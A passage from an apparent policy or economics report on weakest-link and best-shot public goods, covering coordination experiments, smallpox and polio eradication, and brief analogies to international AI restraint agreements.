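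Even a slight departure from the strict minimum can bring free riding back. If five identical states value each unit of the good at 10 and have the same effort costs as in the treaty example, any common effort up to 10 is an equilibrium under the strict minimum. Under Cornes and Hartley's function with equal weights and any ρ below 1, however negative, a small cut by one state when all five make equal efforts lowers the good by only a fifth of the cut. Each state therefore values a unit of its own effort at 2 rather than 10, and the only equilibrium is for each to make an effort of 2. Each then nets 18, compared with 50 if all had chosen 10.

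Adding states makes this equilibrium worse because each state's effort has a smaller effect. Cornes and Hartley use such limits to choose among the many equilibria of the strict weakest-link game, and the one they select is not generally the best. Whether free riding disappears therefore depends on how sharply the good falls when one state does slightly less.

Arce and Sandler also find several kinds of equilibrium in a weaker-link game where two states can each give 0, 1 or 2 units. With weakly diminishing returns, seven of the nine combinations are equilibria. In some, one state gives nothing, and in others, one state gives 1 unit while the other gives 2, which they call easy riding.

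### Necessary participation and self-enforcing participation

Whether a weakest-link good needs every state to take part depends on how efforts combine and on whether other states can do a missing state's share. People often confuse this with whether every state will want to take part if the others do, which depends on each state's own costs and benefits.

With identical states and b = 2, both claims are true, although it is also self-enforcing for no state to contribute. The states need reassurance that the others will contribute, for example from visible effort, rather than penalties. If one state's benefit falls to 0.5 while its cost stays at 1, its participation is just as necessary, but it won't contribute even if it is certain that everyone else will. Reassurance won't help in that case, so the others have to pay the state, do the work for it or threaten it with something worse than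 the loss from contributing.

Participation can also be self-enforcing without being necessary. In the ten-state climate example where the tenth member's joining triggered large extra cuts, the full treaty was stable, but a treaty of four would still have reduced emissions.

A good that requires effort from every state does not always require every state to sign a treaty. In the group with one reluctant state, two of the five states signed, but all five made the effort. Counting signatories would have put participation at 40 per cent.

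## Laboratory tests of weakest-link coordination

In theory, players of a weakest-link game can settle on any common level of effort from zero to the maximum. Economists have run experiments since the 1980s to see which level people reach.

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, compared public goods whose level is set by the sum, the minimum or the maximum of individual contributions. They wanted to know why people free ride less than standard theory predicts, and one possible explanation was that some public goods don't depend on the total contributed. Players moved in turn in one version of the experiment and chose at the same time in the other.

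If players move in turn and the smallest contribution sets the level of the public good, they should reach full effort, because later players will match earlier ones. If the largest contribution sets the level, the first player does best by giving nothing and leaving the second to contribute. For example, if each of two players can give up to 10 units, and a unit is worth 2 to each player and costs its contributor 1, the second player will supply all 10 units alone. Free riding should therefore be least under the minimum rule and greatest under the maximum rule.

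Harrison and Hirshleifer's results strongly confirmed the predictions for all three rules when players moved in turn, but players who moved simultaneously made only partial progress toward the theoretical ideal. Much of the difficulty seems to come from having to act before seeing what others do. States could avoid some of this difficulty by joining an agreement one after another, if each can see what earlier members have done and those members can't easily undo it.

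### The minimum-effort game

Most later experiments use a game from *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). In each round, each player privately picks a whole number from 1 to 7, which represents effort. The player earns 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number in the group, minus 10 cents times their own number. The table gives the earnings in cents.

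| Own number | Lowest is 1 | Lowest is 2 | Lowest is 3 | Lowest is 4 | Lowest is 5 | Lowest is 6 | Lowest is 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | 60 | 80 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 3 | 50 | 70 | 90 | – | – | – | – |
| 4 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | – | – | – |
| 5 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 | 110 | – | – |
| 6 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 | – |
| 7 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 | 110 | 130 |

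Everyone earns the most if all choose 7. But if 7 and 1 are the only choices, choosing 7 earns more on average only when there is more than a 50 per cent chance that everyone else chooses it too. In a group of 16 whose members decide independently, each of the others would have to be about 95 per cent likely to choose 7.

Van Huyck and colleagues ran the game with seven groups of 14 to 16 people. After the third round, the lowest number was 1 in every group. Pairs who stayed together did far better, and 12 of the 14 pairs reached 7. These figures come from the economist Roberto Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, who combined them with results from four other studies. His summary gives the lowest number in each group in the fifth round:

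| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest number was 7 | Lowest number was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

The sharpest drop in full cooperation comes between two players and three. Most of the larger sizes rest on only a handful of groups.

Large groups fail even when most of their members start out optimistic. In *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2011) ran the same game with three groups of 24 people. In the first round, 44 per cent of the players chose 7 and only 7 per cent chose 1, but that was enough to bring the minimum down to 1 in all three groups. If each player has a 7 per cent chance of choosing 1, the chance that at least one does so is 14 per cent in a pair, 44 per cent in a group of eight and 82 per cent in a group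 of 24.

Once players see a low minimum, they reduce their effort, since any effort above the minimum is wasted. By the thirteenth round, at least 90 per cent of players in the groups of 24 were choosing 1 or 2. In Weber's model, each player moves part of the way from their last number toward the group's last minimum, with some random error. A player who chose 7 in a group with a minimum of 1 might choose 4 next.

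One player can lower the minimum by mistake, but raising it again usually takes more than one. Weber notes that the large groups never recovered after falling to 1. *Do we all coordinate in the long run* mentions that a group might recover if everyone happens to try a higher number at the same time. This is more likely in a longer game, but players may also try numbers below the last minimum.

Some large groups do coordinate well. Riedl and colleagues also ran the game with eight groups of eight people. Three reached 7 and stayed there for rounds 13 to 24, one managed a minimum of 3 toward the end, and four sank toward 1. They also cite experiments in which pairs did badly because effort cost more or because partners changed between rounds. An agreement between two states would therefore have the best chance if they deal with each other repeatedly and the burden of effort is small relative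 to its benefit.

### Growing a group from two to twelve

Weber noticed that big firms and communities often coordinate well, unlike large laboratory groups, and that most of these firms and communities started small. He tested whether growth could explain the difference, using Van Huyck's game with every payoff lowered by 40 cents.

Each session had twelve students. In five control sessions, all twelve played from the start, for twelve rounds. In twelve growth sessions, which lasted 22 rounds, two students played the first five or six rounds and the other ten then joined, nearly always one at a time. Everyone knew the schedule in advance. While waiting, participants earned a fixed amount, which Weber kept secret so that it wouldn't influence their choices.

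In nine of the growth sessions, newcomers had seen the group's minimum in every earlier round, and everyone knew this. In the other three, newcomers waited in another room and knew nothing of the group's history.

| | Number of groups | Minimum on first reaching twelve | Minimum in fourth round with twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve from the start | 5 | 4 or lower | 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Grown, newcomers informed | 9 | 7, 7, 7, 5, 4, 3, 1, 1, 1 | 7, 7, 5, 4, 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
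| Grown, newcomers uninformed | 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Three of the nine groups with informed newcomers grew to twelve members without their minimum falling below 7, and one of these kept a minimum of 7 to the end. The minimum eventually fell to 1 in all five control groups. This evidence is only suggestive, because the advantage of informed growth is not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level when each group counts as one observation.

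The three groups whose newcomers had no information about past play had all fallen below 7 by the time they had four members, and to 1 by the time they had eight. In each group, at least six of the ten newcomers chose a number below 7 the first time they played. Existing members also had reason to be cautious, because they knew the newcomers hadn't seen their record. An agreement meant to add members therefore needs a public record of compliance, and current members must be confident that new ones know it.

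Each time a group grows, it risks a lower minimum, even with good information. Across all the growth sessions, the minimum fell 34 times, and 24 of those falls came in a round when someone joined. In one group, the minimum tended to drop by one whenever the group grew, and several members began lowering their numbers in advance, apparently because they had learned to expect the drop.

The speed of growth also mattered. In a separate experiment by Weber, one participant in each of four sessions acted as a manager and decided when to add people. All four managers initially added people too fast, and the minimum fell. Two of them started again more slowly and reached twelve members with minimums of 6 and 7. Weber suggests that a group may do better if it admits people when it meets certain conditions rather than on fixed dates. A treaty that followed this approach would invite new members only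 once current members were complying reliably.

A global weakest-link good depends on every state from the start, whereas the first two players' earnings in the experiment depended only on their own two numbers. Had the ten people waiting counted as players choosing 1, the first two would have gained nothing by choosing 7 and would soon have stopped doing so. Similarly, two states can't eradicate a disease while it still circulates in ten others. Weber's result applies more directly to goods that a few states can first produce for themselves, such as a region free of the disease. It could also apply to a global good if the first members get some other benefit from cooperating while they wait for the rest.

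### Talk, bonuses and the choice of partners

Players in these games couldn't speak to each other, whereas governments negotiate constantly. But in the experiments that Riedl and colleagues review, communication and leadership lead to full cooperation only in very small groups, and results for somewhat larger ones are mixed. *Do we all coordinate in the long run* describes an experiment in which each generation of players could advise the next. Most groups still failed to coordinate efficiently, except in one treatment where the experimenters manipulated the advice. Founding states may be able to reach high effort by talking to each other, but their advice may not be enough to keep later members there.

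Bonuses for high effort also help somewhat. According to Riedl and colleagues, higher rewards or lower costs moved groups of four toward better outcomes, though not all the way to the best one. The payoff table suggests why such improvement is harder in larger groups. If effort cost 5 cents a unit instead of 10, choosing 7 over 1 would be worthwhile if there were a one-quarter chance that everyone else chose 7, rather than a one-half chance. In a group of four, the required chance of each other member choosing 7 would fall from 79 to 63 per cent. In a group of 16, it would fall only from about 95 to 91 per cent. A subsidy of a given size therefore reduces the trust members need in one another more in a small founding group than in a large one.

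Letting players choose their partners had a much larger effect. In the main experiment by Riedl and colleagues, players in each round picked a number from 1 to 7 and named the group members they wanted to interact with. Two players interacted only if both agreed. A player's earnings depended on the lowest number picked by the player or their partners, and were proportional to the share of the group they interacted with.

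In a group of eight where seven players choose 7 and one chooses 1, a player who chooses 7 and interacts with everyone earns 10 points. If that player refuses to interact with the low player, they earn six-sevenths of 130, or about 111. The low player earns nothing if everyone refuses.

| Average over 30 rounds | Fixed partners | Chosen partners |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest number, groups of 8 | 2.93 | 6.27 |
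| Lowest number, groups of 24 | 1.00 | 5.41 |
| Total earnings in points, groups of 8 | 630 | 913 |
| Total earnings in points, groups of 24 | 1,493 | 2,444 |

With partner choice, nine of the ten eight-player groups reached a minimum of 7 within ten rounds. Partner choice also worked in groups of 24, although only three groups of that size played each version. The study's theoretical benchmark assumes that players respond only to the previous round and sometimes make mistakes. It predicted that everyone would end up at 1 with or without partner choice.

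Players rarely excluded anyone who had contributed at least as much as they had. They excluded the lowest contributor among their partners in 38.5 per cent of cases. Most low contributors contributed more after being excluded, and the others usually took them back. Players were often willing to exclude someone at the expense of their own immediate earnings, which fell in just over half of cases.

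An agreement that uses exclusion in this way can start with many members. In the groups of 24, 88 per cent of possible links formed in the first round. That share fell to 59 per cent by the third round, as players dropped low contributors, and was at least 97 per cent from the eleventh round on. A treaty that worked the same way would invite many states, suspend those that did too little and readmit them once they improved. In the later rounds almost nobody excluded anyone, so a treaty could rely on the threat of exclusion even if outsiders never saw its members use it.

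With a global good, however, exclusion can't protect members from an outsider's low effort. Riedl and colleagues note that countries can restrict travel from places with weak disease controls, but that protects only the countries imposing the restriction. Exclusion might still work as a punishment if members could withhold something else the outsider wants. *Efficient coordination in weakest link games* (2016), the published version of the study, reports that partner choice improves results even when exclusion does not materially affect the excluded player. This suggests that part of the benefit comes from protecting high contributors, which exclusion from a treaty on a global good wouldn't do.

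Players can also sort themselves by leaving groups and merging them. *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2017) let players do both in a weakest-link game where larger groups could earn more. In most communities, small groups with high effort formed first and grew into large, efficient ones. Their members seemed to share a norm of full effort and to understand that nobody would panic over an occasional dip in effort. Early doubters eventually joined. An expanding agreement might likewise need to tolerate brief lapses, since a strict response to the lowest effort can turn one mistake into a collapse.

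The choice of founders may also matter. In *The Surprising Capacity of the Company You Keep*, Gächter, Starmer and Tufano (2019) measured how close group members felt to one another. In a series of experiments, including a pre-registered replication, they found that closer groups were more likely to reach better outcomes in weakest-link games. They attribute the effect mainly to beliefs about what others will do rather than to greater generosity. This favours starting with states that already trust each other, although their trust may not extend to later members.

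More recent work suggests another reason to begin with few members. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) studied whether people supplying a public good could set up institutions to change the rules, such as by introducing sanctions or binding commitments. Earlier experiments had found that such institutions helped groups of around four, but in Detemple and Kosfeld's groups of eight or twelve, they almost never formed. States may therefore find it easier to agree on enforcement rules while they are few, though we can't tell from this finding whether rules made by four members would survive if eight more joined.

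### From students to states

The sums in these experiments were small. In van Huyck's game, each player earned only 60 cents more per round if everyone chose the highest effort than if everyone chose the lowest. For a player who cares only about average earnings, multiplying every payoff by a million wouldn't change the one-half chance needed to justify choosing 7. A government that feared a large loss might demand better odds. It would also have more reason to pay for inspections and negotiations, so it's unclear whether higher stakes would help or hurt cooperation.

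The players also had unusually good information. They knew the payoffs, and Weber wrote the group's minimum on a board after every round. In Riedl and colleagues' experiment, players could look up every earlier choice by anyone in their group. A government, by contrast, may not know how much effort another is making, or may learn of a lapse years later. Informed growth and exclusion both depend on knowing who did what, so the laboratory results probably overstate how well these methods would work where compliance is hard to observe.

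All the players had the same payoffs and did best when everyone chose 7. A player who chose 1 was likely to be cautious rather than opposed to cooperation, so reassurance or temporary exclusion could change their mind. A growing agreement between countries could still stall, however good its record, when it reached a country that loses by contributing. We can learn little from experiments with identical players about how well payments or threats would work on such a country.

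Players also had little to gain from another player's failure. If everyone chooses 7, each earns $1.30. A player who drops to 6 loses 10 cents, earning $1.20, but ends up 10 cents ahead of the others, who earn $1.10. In several of Weber's grown groups, a few people lowered their numbers in the last rounds, and he suggests that some may have wanted to do better than the others. If states gain materially from being ahead, as they may in developing frontier AI, they have a stronger reason to abandon restraint than these players had to lower their numbers.

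## Smallpox and polio eradication as tests of universal participation

Smallpox returned to Botswana in 1972 when people brought the virus in from South Africa. Every country without smallpox ran the same risk, so none could safely stop vaccinating while the virus survived anywhere. The United States had no endemic smallpox by the 1950s, yet in 1968 it spent $93 million on 14 million vaccinations, and nine people died of complications. These figures come from *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter by Fenner, Henderson and colleagues (1988) in the official World Health Organization (WHO) history of smallpox eradication.

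A country *eliminates* a disease when it stops the disease spreading within its borders, and the world *eradicates* the disease when every country has done so. Barrett (2003), in *Global Disease Eradication*, uses a standard formula from epidemiology to show why this makes eradication a weakest-link good. Let R₀ be the number of people that one infected person would infect if nobody were immune. If a vaccine protects a share p of the population, each case leads to (1 − p)R₀ new cases. The disease dies out once that number falls below 1, so the share protected has to reach a critical level:

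p\* = 1 − 1/R₀

For polio, R₀ is about 6, so p\* is about 83 per cent. With 80 per cent of people immune, each case leads to 1.2 more and the virus persists. With 85 per cent immune, each case leads to 0.9 more and the virus fades out. Eradication requires every country to reach the critical level:

min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ) ≥ p\*

If nine countries have vaccination rates of 95 per cent and a tenth has a rate of 70 per cent, the average is 92.5 per cent, but the virus survives in the tenth. Unlike the height of the lowest dyke on Anarchia, the lowest vaccination rate matters for eradication only when it crosses the critical level. Raising it from 40 to 70 per cent prevents a lot of illness, but the virus still survives, so the other countries must keep vaccinating.

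The formula treats each country as a single well-mixed population, but a virus can survive in one district. Barrett (2004) therefore says in *Eradication versus control* that eradication depends on the locality with the least favourable conditions.

### The smallpox campaign

The Soviet Union proposed a global campaign against smallpox in 1958, and the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, approved it unanimously a year later, but little action followed. According to the Center for Global Development's *Eradicating Smallpox*, WHO spent only about $0.5 million a year on the campaign in the early 1960s, and health services reported perhaps one in a hundred cases.

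In 1966, the Assembly agreed to spend $2.4 million a year on an intensified programme, by a margin of two votes according to Barrett. The programme began on 1 January 1967, when smallpox was endemic in 31 countries or territories. Each year, 10 to 15 million people there caught it and 1.5 to 2 million died.

The original plan was to vaccinate at least 80 per cent of the people in endemic areas. Some districts in India reported 90 per cent coverage and still had outbreaks, partly because vaccinators met their quotas by vaccinating the same schoolchildren repeatedly while missing children who weren't in school.

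Campaign staff had more success with surveillance and containment, which includes what is now called ring vaccination. Teams searched villages, markets and houses for anyone with the rash. When they found a case, they isolated the patient, traced contacts and vaccinated everyone nearby, including people already vaccinated. The method suited smallpox because the rash was easy to recognise and people without symptoms didn't spread the virus. Patients also tended to go to bed as they became infectious, so they infected few others.

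This method reduced what the weakest country had to do. Under Barrett's formula, each country needs high immunity throughout its population, but a health service that couldn't achieve this might still be able to find each outbreak and vaccinate the people around it. A freeze-dried vaccine that withstood heat also helped, as did a new two-pronged needle that cost half a cent and that a villager could learn to use in about 15 minutes.

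Seventeen of 21 countries in western and central Africa, including some of the world's poorest, were free of smallpox within two years. By September 1973, the disease was endemic only in Bangladesh, India, Nepal, Pakistan and Ethiopia. Bangladesh had stopped transmission in 1970, but refugees brought the virus back after its war of independence. Pakistan stopped transmission in 1974 and the other three Asian countries in 1975. In Ethiopia, during a civil war, staff used helicopters and local volunteers to contain the last outbreak in August 1976. By then refugees had carried the virus into Somalia, where the last natural case occurred in October 1977.

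The Assembly had endorsed the goal unanimously, so the difficulty was getting these countries' governments to act on it. WHO couldn't compel them, so its staff relied on persuasion and sometimes appealed directly to heads of state when lower officials didn't respond. WHO also paid for petrol, vehicle repairs and field allowances in western and central Africa, because American rules prevented the United States from paying for them. In India, the programme gave small sums to beggar families with smallpox so that they would stay in isolation.

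Countries would stop vaccinating only if they believed the virus was gone everywhere, and some governments had concealed cases. WHO therefore sent international commissions of scientists to check countries at least two years after their last known case. Indonesia told its commission that members could go anywhere, see any record and question anyone, and most other countries followed its example. In all, 22 commissions visited 63 countries before the World Health Assembly declared smallpox eradicated in May 1980.

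### Why rich states paid and no treaty was needed

Fenner and colleagues estimate what the campaign cost and what smallpox had been costing the world each year:

| | Millions of US dollars |
|---|---|
| International contributions to the campaign, 1967–79 | 98 |
| Spending by endemic countries, 1967–79 | about 200 |
| Cost of smallpox to developing countries in 1967 | over 1,000 |
| Cost of smallpox to industrialised countries in 1967 | about 350 |
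| Cost of smallpox to the United States alone in 1968 | 150 |

Barrett explains the campaign's success by asking when the last infected country would choose to eliminate a disease. Suppose the disease costs that country 1 a year, in illness and vaccination, and costs the rest of the world 99 a year. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, saving 1 a year for ever is worth about 33 today. If elimination costs the last country 20, it will go ahead once all the others have done so, even if it ignores their savings. When every country is in this position, eradication is a coordination game, and each country needs only an assurance that the others will eliminate the disease too.

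If elimination costs 50, the last country will refuse, even though eradication is worth about 3,300 to the world. Barrett calls this a prisoners' dilemma. Other countries' success can also create this dilemma. When they eliminate the disease, the last country stops importing infections, and its yearly loss may fall from 1 to 0.5. Elimination is then worth only about 17 to that country, so it will refuse to pay even 20.

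However, the rest of the world can afford to make up the difference many times over, and Barrett argues that rich countries had good reason to do this for smallpox. Eradication saved the United States about $150 million a year, which has a present value of $5 billion at a 3 per cent discount rate. The whole international bill was about $100 million, or about eight months of these savings, so the United States would have gained even by paying all of it.

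Poor countries didn't need much persuading either. India stood to gain about as much each year as the United States, mainly by avoiding illness, while the extra cost of eliminating smallpox was only about $17 million. India had tried on its own and failed because it lacked the technical and managerial expertise. It could accept help without giving up anything it valued, and donors had to pay only for what poor countries couldn't do themselves, about a third of the total cost.

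The campaign therefore needed no treaty to punish free riders, and ran on Assembly resolutions, voluntary contributions and national programmes. The vaccination coalition in the model by Klepac and colleagues is small because the model assumes that countries must vaccinate indefinitely, so one country's efforts reduce its neighbours' reason to vaccinate. Eradication, by contrast, offers a permanent saving, but only if every country eliminates the disease.

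Barrett puts the worldwide benefit-cost ratio at about 450 to 1. This figure leaves out the $200 million that endemic countries spent, and it is uncertain because most of the benefit is an estimate of lost production extrapolated from India. Including the endemic countries' spending lowers the ratio to about 150 to 1. Also excluding all benefits to developing countries lowers it to about 39 to 1, which is still an excellent return. The case for American funding is firmer because it rests on a direct study of American costs.

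Despite these returns, cash contributions from all donors together came to less than $200,000 a year in the campaign's first seven years. *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett, 2007) concludes that the effort "very nearly failed" and suggests two reasons for the shortage. The United States may have held back in the hope that others would pay, or because it thought that countries sharing the benefit should share the cost. And although no political group opposed eradication, none gained enough from it to lobby hard. Sweden and other countries eventually helped fill the gap. A government may be slow to act even when cooperation is clearly in its state's interest.

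### Polio since 1988

The World Health Assembly resolved in 1988 to eradicate polio by 2000. The disease was then paralysing an estimated 350,000 people a year, mostly children, in more than 125 countries. By 2003, wild poliovirus was endemic in only six countries, and Barrett expected the campaign to reach zero cases around 2005.

In August 2003, several states in northern Nigeria stopped vaccinating against polio. Political and religious leaders there claimed that the vaccine could make girls infertile or infect children with HIV. Kano, the most populous of these states, resumed vaccination about eleven months later, after officials agreed to use vaccine from Indonesia, a mainly Muslim country. By then, the virus was spreading abroad from northern Nigeria. Over the next few years, it reached about twenty countries that had been free of polio, including Indonesia.

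Nigeria's national government supported vaccination throughout the boycott. The weakest link was a group of state governments that had never made any international commitments, so a stricter agreement between countries might have made no difference. Nigeria eventually stopped transmission, and in 2020 WHO's African region was certified free of wild polio.

The oral vaccine can also cause outbreaks, because it contains live, weakened virus that vaccinated children can pass on. The virus soon dies out in a well-vaccinated community, but where many children are unprotected, it can circulate long enough to regain the ability to paralyse. In 2016, countries stopped using the part of the vaccine that protects against type 2 poliovirus, because wild type 2 had disappeared and most vaccine-derived outbreaks came from that strain. But type 2 outbreaks continued, and immunity to type 2 fell. Vaccine-derived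 viruses paralysed more than a thousand people in 2020.

Because of these outbreaks, a country can become a new source of infection years after it has eliminated wild polio. More effort does not always help, because vaccinating only some children in a poorly protected area can start an outbreak that a full campaign would have prevented.

Wild polio is now endemic only in Afghanistan and Pakistan, and the two are moving in opposite directions:

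| | Afghanistan | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in 2025 | 21 | 31 |
| Cases in 2026, to late October | 42 | 7 |
| Positive sewage samples in 2026, to August | 58 | 118 |

Afghanistan and Pakistan together had 49 polio cases by late October 2026, compared with 52 in all of 2025. The 2026 total is likely to rise, because the latest Afghan patients in *Afghanistan reports 6 wild poliovius cases in past week* (Herriman, 2026) fell ill six to eight weeks before the announcement. Pakistan alone had an estimated 20,000 cases a year in the early 1990s. The Afghan counts come from Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). *Pakistan reports 6th polio case of 2026* (Herriman, 2026) gives Pakistan's 2025 total and its first six cases of 2026, and a seventh followed later in October.

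Pakistan's low case count may understate how widely polio is circulating there. Khaama Press' *Afghanistan Records 4 New Polio Cases as 2026 Total Rises to 19* (2026) reports that twice as many sewage samples contained the virus in Pakistan as in Afghanistan, although this may partly reflect how many samples each country tested.

The campaign's target dates have slipped repeatedly. In 2024, its organisers moved the date for certifying the end of wild polio from 2026 to the end of 2027 and raised the budget through 2029 to $6.9 billion. Donors pledged about $1.9 billion in December 2025, but the campaign was still several hundred million dollars short. The 2027 date now looks unachievable, because certification requires a long period without any wild virus and children were still falling ill in September 2026.

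### Why polio has taken longer

Polio is harder to eradicate than smallpox for biological reasons, several of which Fenner and colleagues pointed out in 1988, the year the polio campaign began.

| | Smallpox | Polio |
|---|---|---|
| Can health workers see who is spreading it? | Yes, from the rash | Rarely, since far fewer than 1 in 100 infections cause paralysis |
| Doses needed | One | At least three of the oral vaccine |
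| Storage | Vaccine withstands heat | Oral vaccine needs refrigeration almost until use |
| Can the vaccine virus cause outbreaks of the disease? | No | Yes, with the oral vaccine |

The first difference largely rules out ring vaccination. By the time one child is paralysed, hundreds of others may have had the virus without anyone noticing. A common estimate for the type of virus that remains is that one infection in 200 causes paralysis. At that rate, Afghanistan's 42 cases imply more than 8,000 infections. Teams can't find most of these infected people in order to vaccinate those around them, so they have to vaccinate nearly all young children repeatedly.

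Vaccinators' access, rather than biology, seems to explain why the virus has survived in Afghanistan and Pakistan. India had its last wild case in January 2011, although it had the same virus, dense cities and poor sanitation, and many experts had expected it to be the last country to eliminate polio. India's government could reach most of its territory and kept sending vaccinators back, whereas parts of Afghanistan and north-western Pakistan have been closed to them for long periods.

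Smallpox eradication succeeded in Ethiopia despite civil war. Vaccination teams needed to reach each person only once and could concentrate on places with an outbreak. Polio's biology makes weak control of territory a bigger obstacle to eradication, because teams need regular access to every district and a local commander can do far more damage by turning them away.

Movement across borders makes eradication harder. Afghan health authorities blame this year's rise on the return of refugees from Pakistan, according to Xinhua. The explanation is plausible, since refugees also spread smallpox in the 1970s, but it's also convenient for the authorities. WHO lists gaps in vaccination and restricted access to some communities among the main obstacles.

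Trust matters more when parents have to agree to many visits. Suspicion in Kano grew partly out of a 1996 drug trial there by the American company Pfizer, during which children died. In Pakistan, the US Central Intelligence Agency used a sham hepatitis vaccination drive in 2011 while looking for Osama bin Laden. Militant leaders in Waziristan, on the Afghan border, banned polio vaccination the following year. The US operation had made it harder for Pakistan, a weakest link in eradication, to vaccinate its children.

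People also have less reason to cooperate as a disease becomes rare. Miller, Barrett and Henderson explain in *Control and Eradication* that each vaccination lowers the chance that anyone still unvaccinated will catch the disease, so the private benefit of the next vaccination falls. A parent in a district with no polio for years may reasonably worry more about measles or clean water. The last cases are also the most expensive to prevent.

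Governments and donors also lose interest in long campaigns. Fenner and colleagues found that it was hard to sustain interest in smallpox for more than about six years, and the polio campaign is in its thirty-ninth year. Caplan and Mamo (2024), in *The challenging concept of eradication*, warn that such long campaigns threaten the commitment of funders, health workers and governments. *Challenges to global measles eradication* reports that polio's overruns have already discouraged donors from fully backing a campaign against measles.

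Delay also weakens the financial case for eradicating polio. Barrett cites an estimate that the United States would save $230 million a year once polio vaccination stopped, which has a present value of about $7.7 billion at a 3 per cent discount rate. If the saving starts 30 years later, its present value is only $3.2 billion. The annual saving may also be smaller than estimated, because many rich countries have replaced the oral vaccine with an injected one and are likely to keep using it for years after eradication.

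Polio would probably spread again if countries relaxed their efforts to eradicate it. *Some lessons for malaria from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative* describes a series of papers in *Science* in 2006 in which some experts questioned whether eradication was feasible and argued for giving up on it and moving the money into routine immunisation. Barrett shows that holding a disease at a very low level for ever is never the best policy if eradication is possible, because countries keep paying heavily for vaccination and never save money by ending it. The world has been in roughly this position with polio for more than twenty years. Stopping now makes sense only if the last two countries are unlikely to succeed, and India and Nigeria both succeeded after many people had doubted that they could.

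### Eradicating a disease without giving up the virus

No state gained by having smallpox within its borders, and none lost power or income when it disappeared. The eradication campaign tested whether countries would make an effort and help those that couldn't manage alone, but not whether they would give up something useful, as an agreement on AI restraint would require.

The virus did have a use as a weapon. The Soviet Union proposed the eradication campaign and donated large amounts of vaccine to it, but also developed smallpox for use in war. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, wrote in his 1999 memoir *Biohazard* that the military kept a stockpile of about twenty tonnes and that work on the virus continued through the 1980s. Many of the details depend on his account, but Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992 that the country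 had run an offensive biological programme. The Soviet Union had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such programmes but does not provide for routine inspections.

Eradication made smallpox a more dangerous weapon. Before 1980, many people in a target country would have had some immunity. Once countries stopped vaccinating, each new generation grew up without any. Ending vaccination saved enough money to make eradication worthwhile for every country, but it also increased the advantage of a state that secretly kept the virus.

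Dozens of laboratories held smallpox virus in the mid-1970s. In 1978, an infection from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, killed a medical photographer, and the risk of another escape became hard to ignore. At WHO's urging, most laboratories destroyed their samples or handed them over. By the mid-1980s, only two officially held the virus, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union. This was easy for most countries because they had no plans to use the virus and little need to study it.

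The last two holders of smallpox virus, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and the Vector institute in Siberia, have been much less willing to destroy their stocks. The World Health Assembly agreed in 1996 that they should do so by June 1999, but then postponed the deadline, and both still hold the virus. Supporters of keeping it say researchers need it to test drugs and vaccines in case someone else has a hidden stock. Critics reply that the known stocks are themselves a danger. Each government's suspicion of the other gives it a reason to keep its stock, even if both would be safer with no virus anywhere.

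Destroying the known stocks wouldn't rule out the virus's return. Miller and colleagues point out that nobody can prove that a virus no longer exists in any laboratory, and that scientists may be able to rebuild one from its published genome. The commissions of the 1970s had an easier job, because smallpox left visible signs on its victims and villagers could report it. Frozen vials are harder to find, and even their owners can lose track of them. In 2014, American government scientists found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, apparently from the 1950s, in a storage room in Bethesda, Maryland.

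## Best-shot goods and who supplies them

The supply of a best-shot good equals the largest single effort to provide it. The discovery of the smallpox vaccine is an example. Edward Jenner, an English country doctor, showed in 1796 that infection with cowpox protected people against smallpox, and within a few years doctors in much of the world were using his method. Once he had published his discovery, repeating it added nothing, whereas eradicating smallpox required help from every country that had the disease.

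Suppose that a best-shot good costs 6 to supply and is worth 10 to state A, 7 to state B and 4 to state C. The table gives what each state nets:

| Who supplies | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 4 | 7 | 4 | 15 |
| B | 10 | 1 | 4 | 15 |
| C | 10 | 7 | −2 | 15 |
| A and B | 4 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

C never supplies the good, because it would rather have 0 than −2. A and B would each supply it if nobody else did, but each would rather the other did. So there are two equilibria without randomizing, one in which A supplies the good and one in which B does. In both, the supplier would lose by stopping, and the other states would gain nothing by supplying it too.

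Cornes and Hartley prove that when states can also choose how much to supply, there is still one equilibrium for each potential supplier. A state is a potential supplier only if it would supply enough of the good that no other state would rather pay for a larger amount itself. Suppose each of two states has welfare equal to the amount of the good multiplied by the income it has left after paying for any it supplies. Either can be the supplier if their incomes are equal. If one has more than twice the other's income, only the richer can be, because the poorer would supply so little that the richer would rather supply more itself.

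Varian claims that only the agent with the highest ratio of benefit to cost will supply a best-shot good, which would rule out the equilibrium where B supplies. His claim holds for summation goods in his model, because that agent tops up whatever the others provide. Under the maximum rule, A can't top up B's effort and would have to incur the full cost of 6 to replace something it already has. Chowdhury and Topolyan (2016), in *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests*, likewise find that the members of a best-shot group who value success most may free ride completely on one who values it less.

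Even when one state supplies the good, it may supply too little. Suppose a better version costs 4 more and is worth 30 per cent more to everyone. The improvement is worth 6.3 to the three states together but only 3 to A, so if A is the supplier it will choose the basic version. B could persuade A to supply the better version by paying it 1.5, and both would be better off.

### Waiting and duplication

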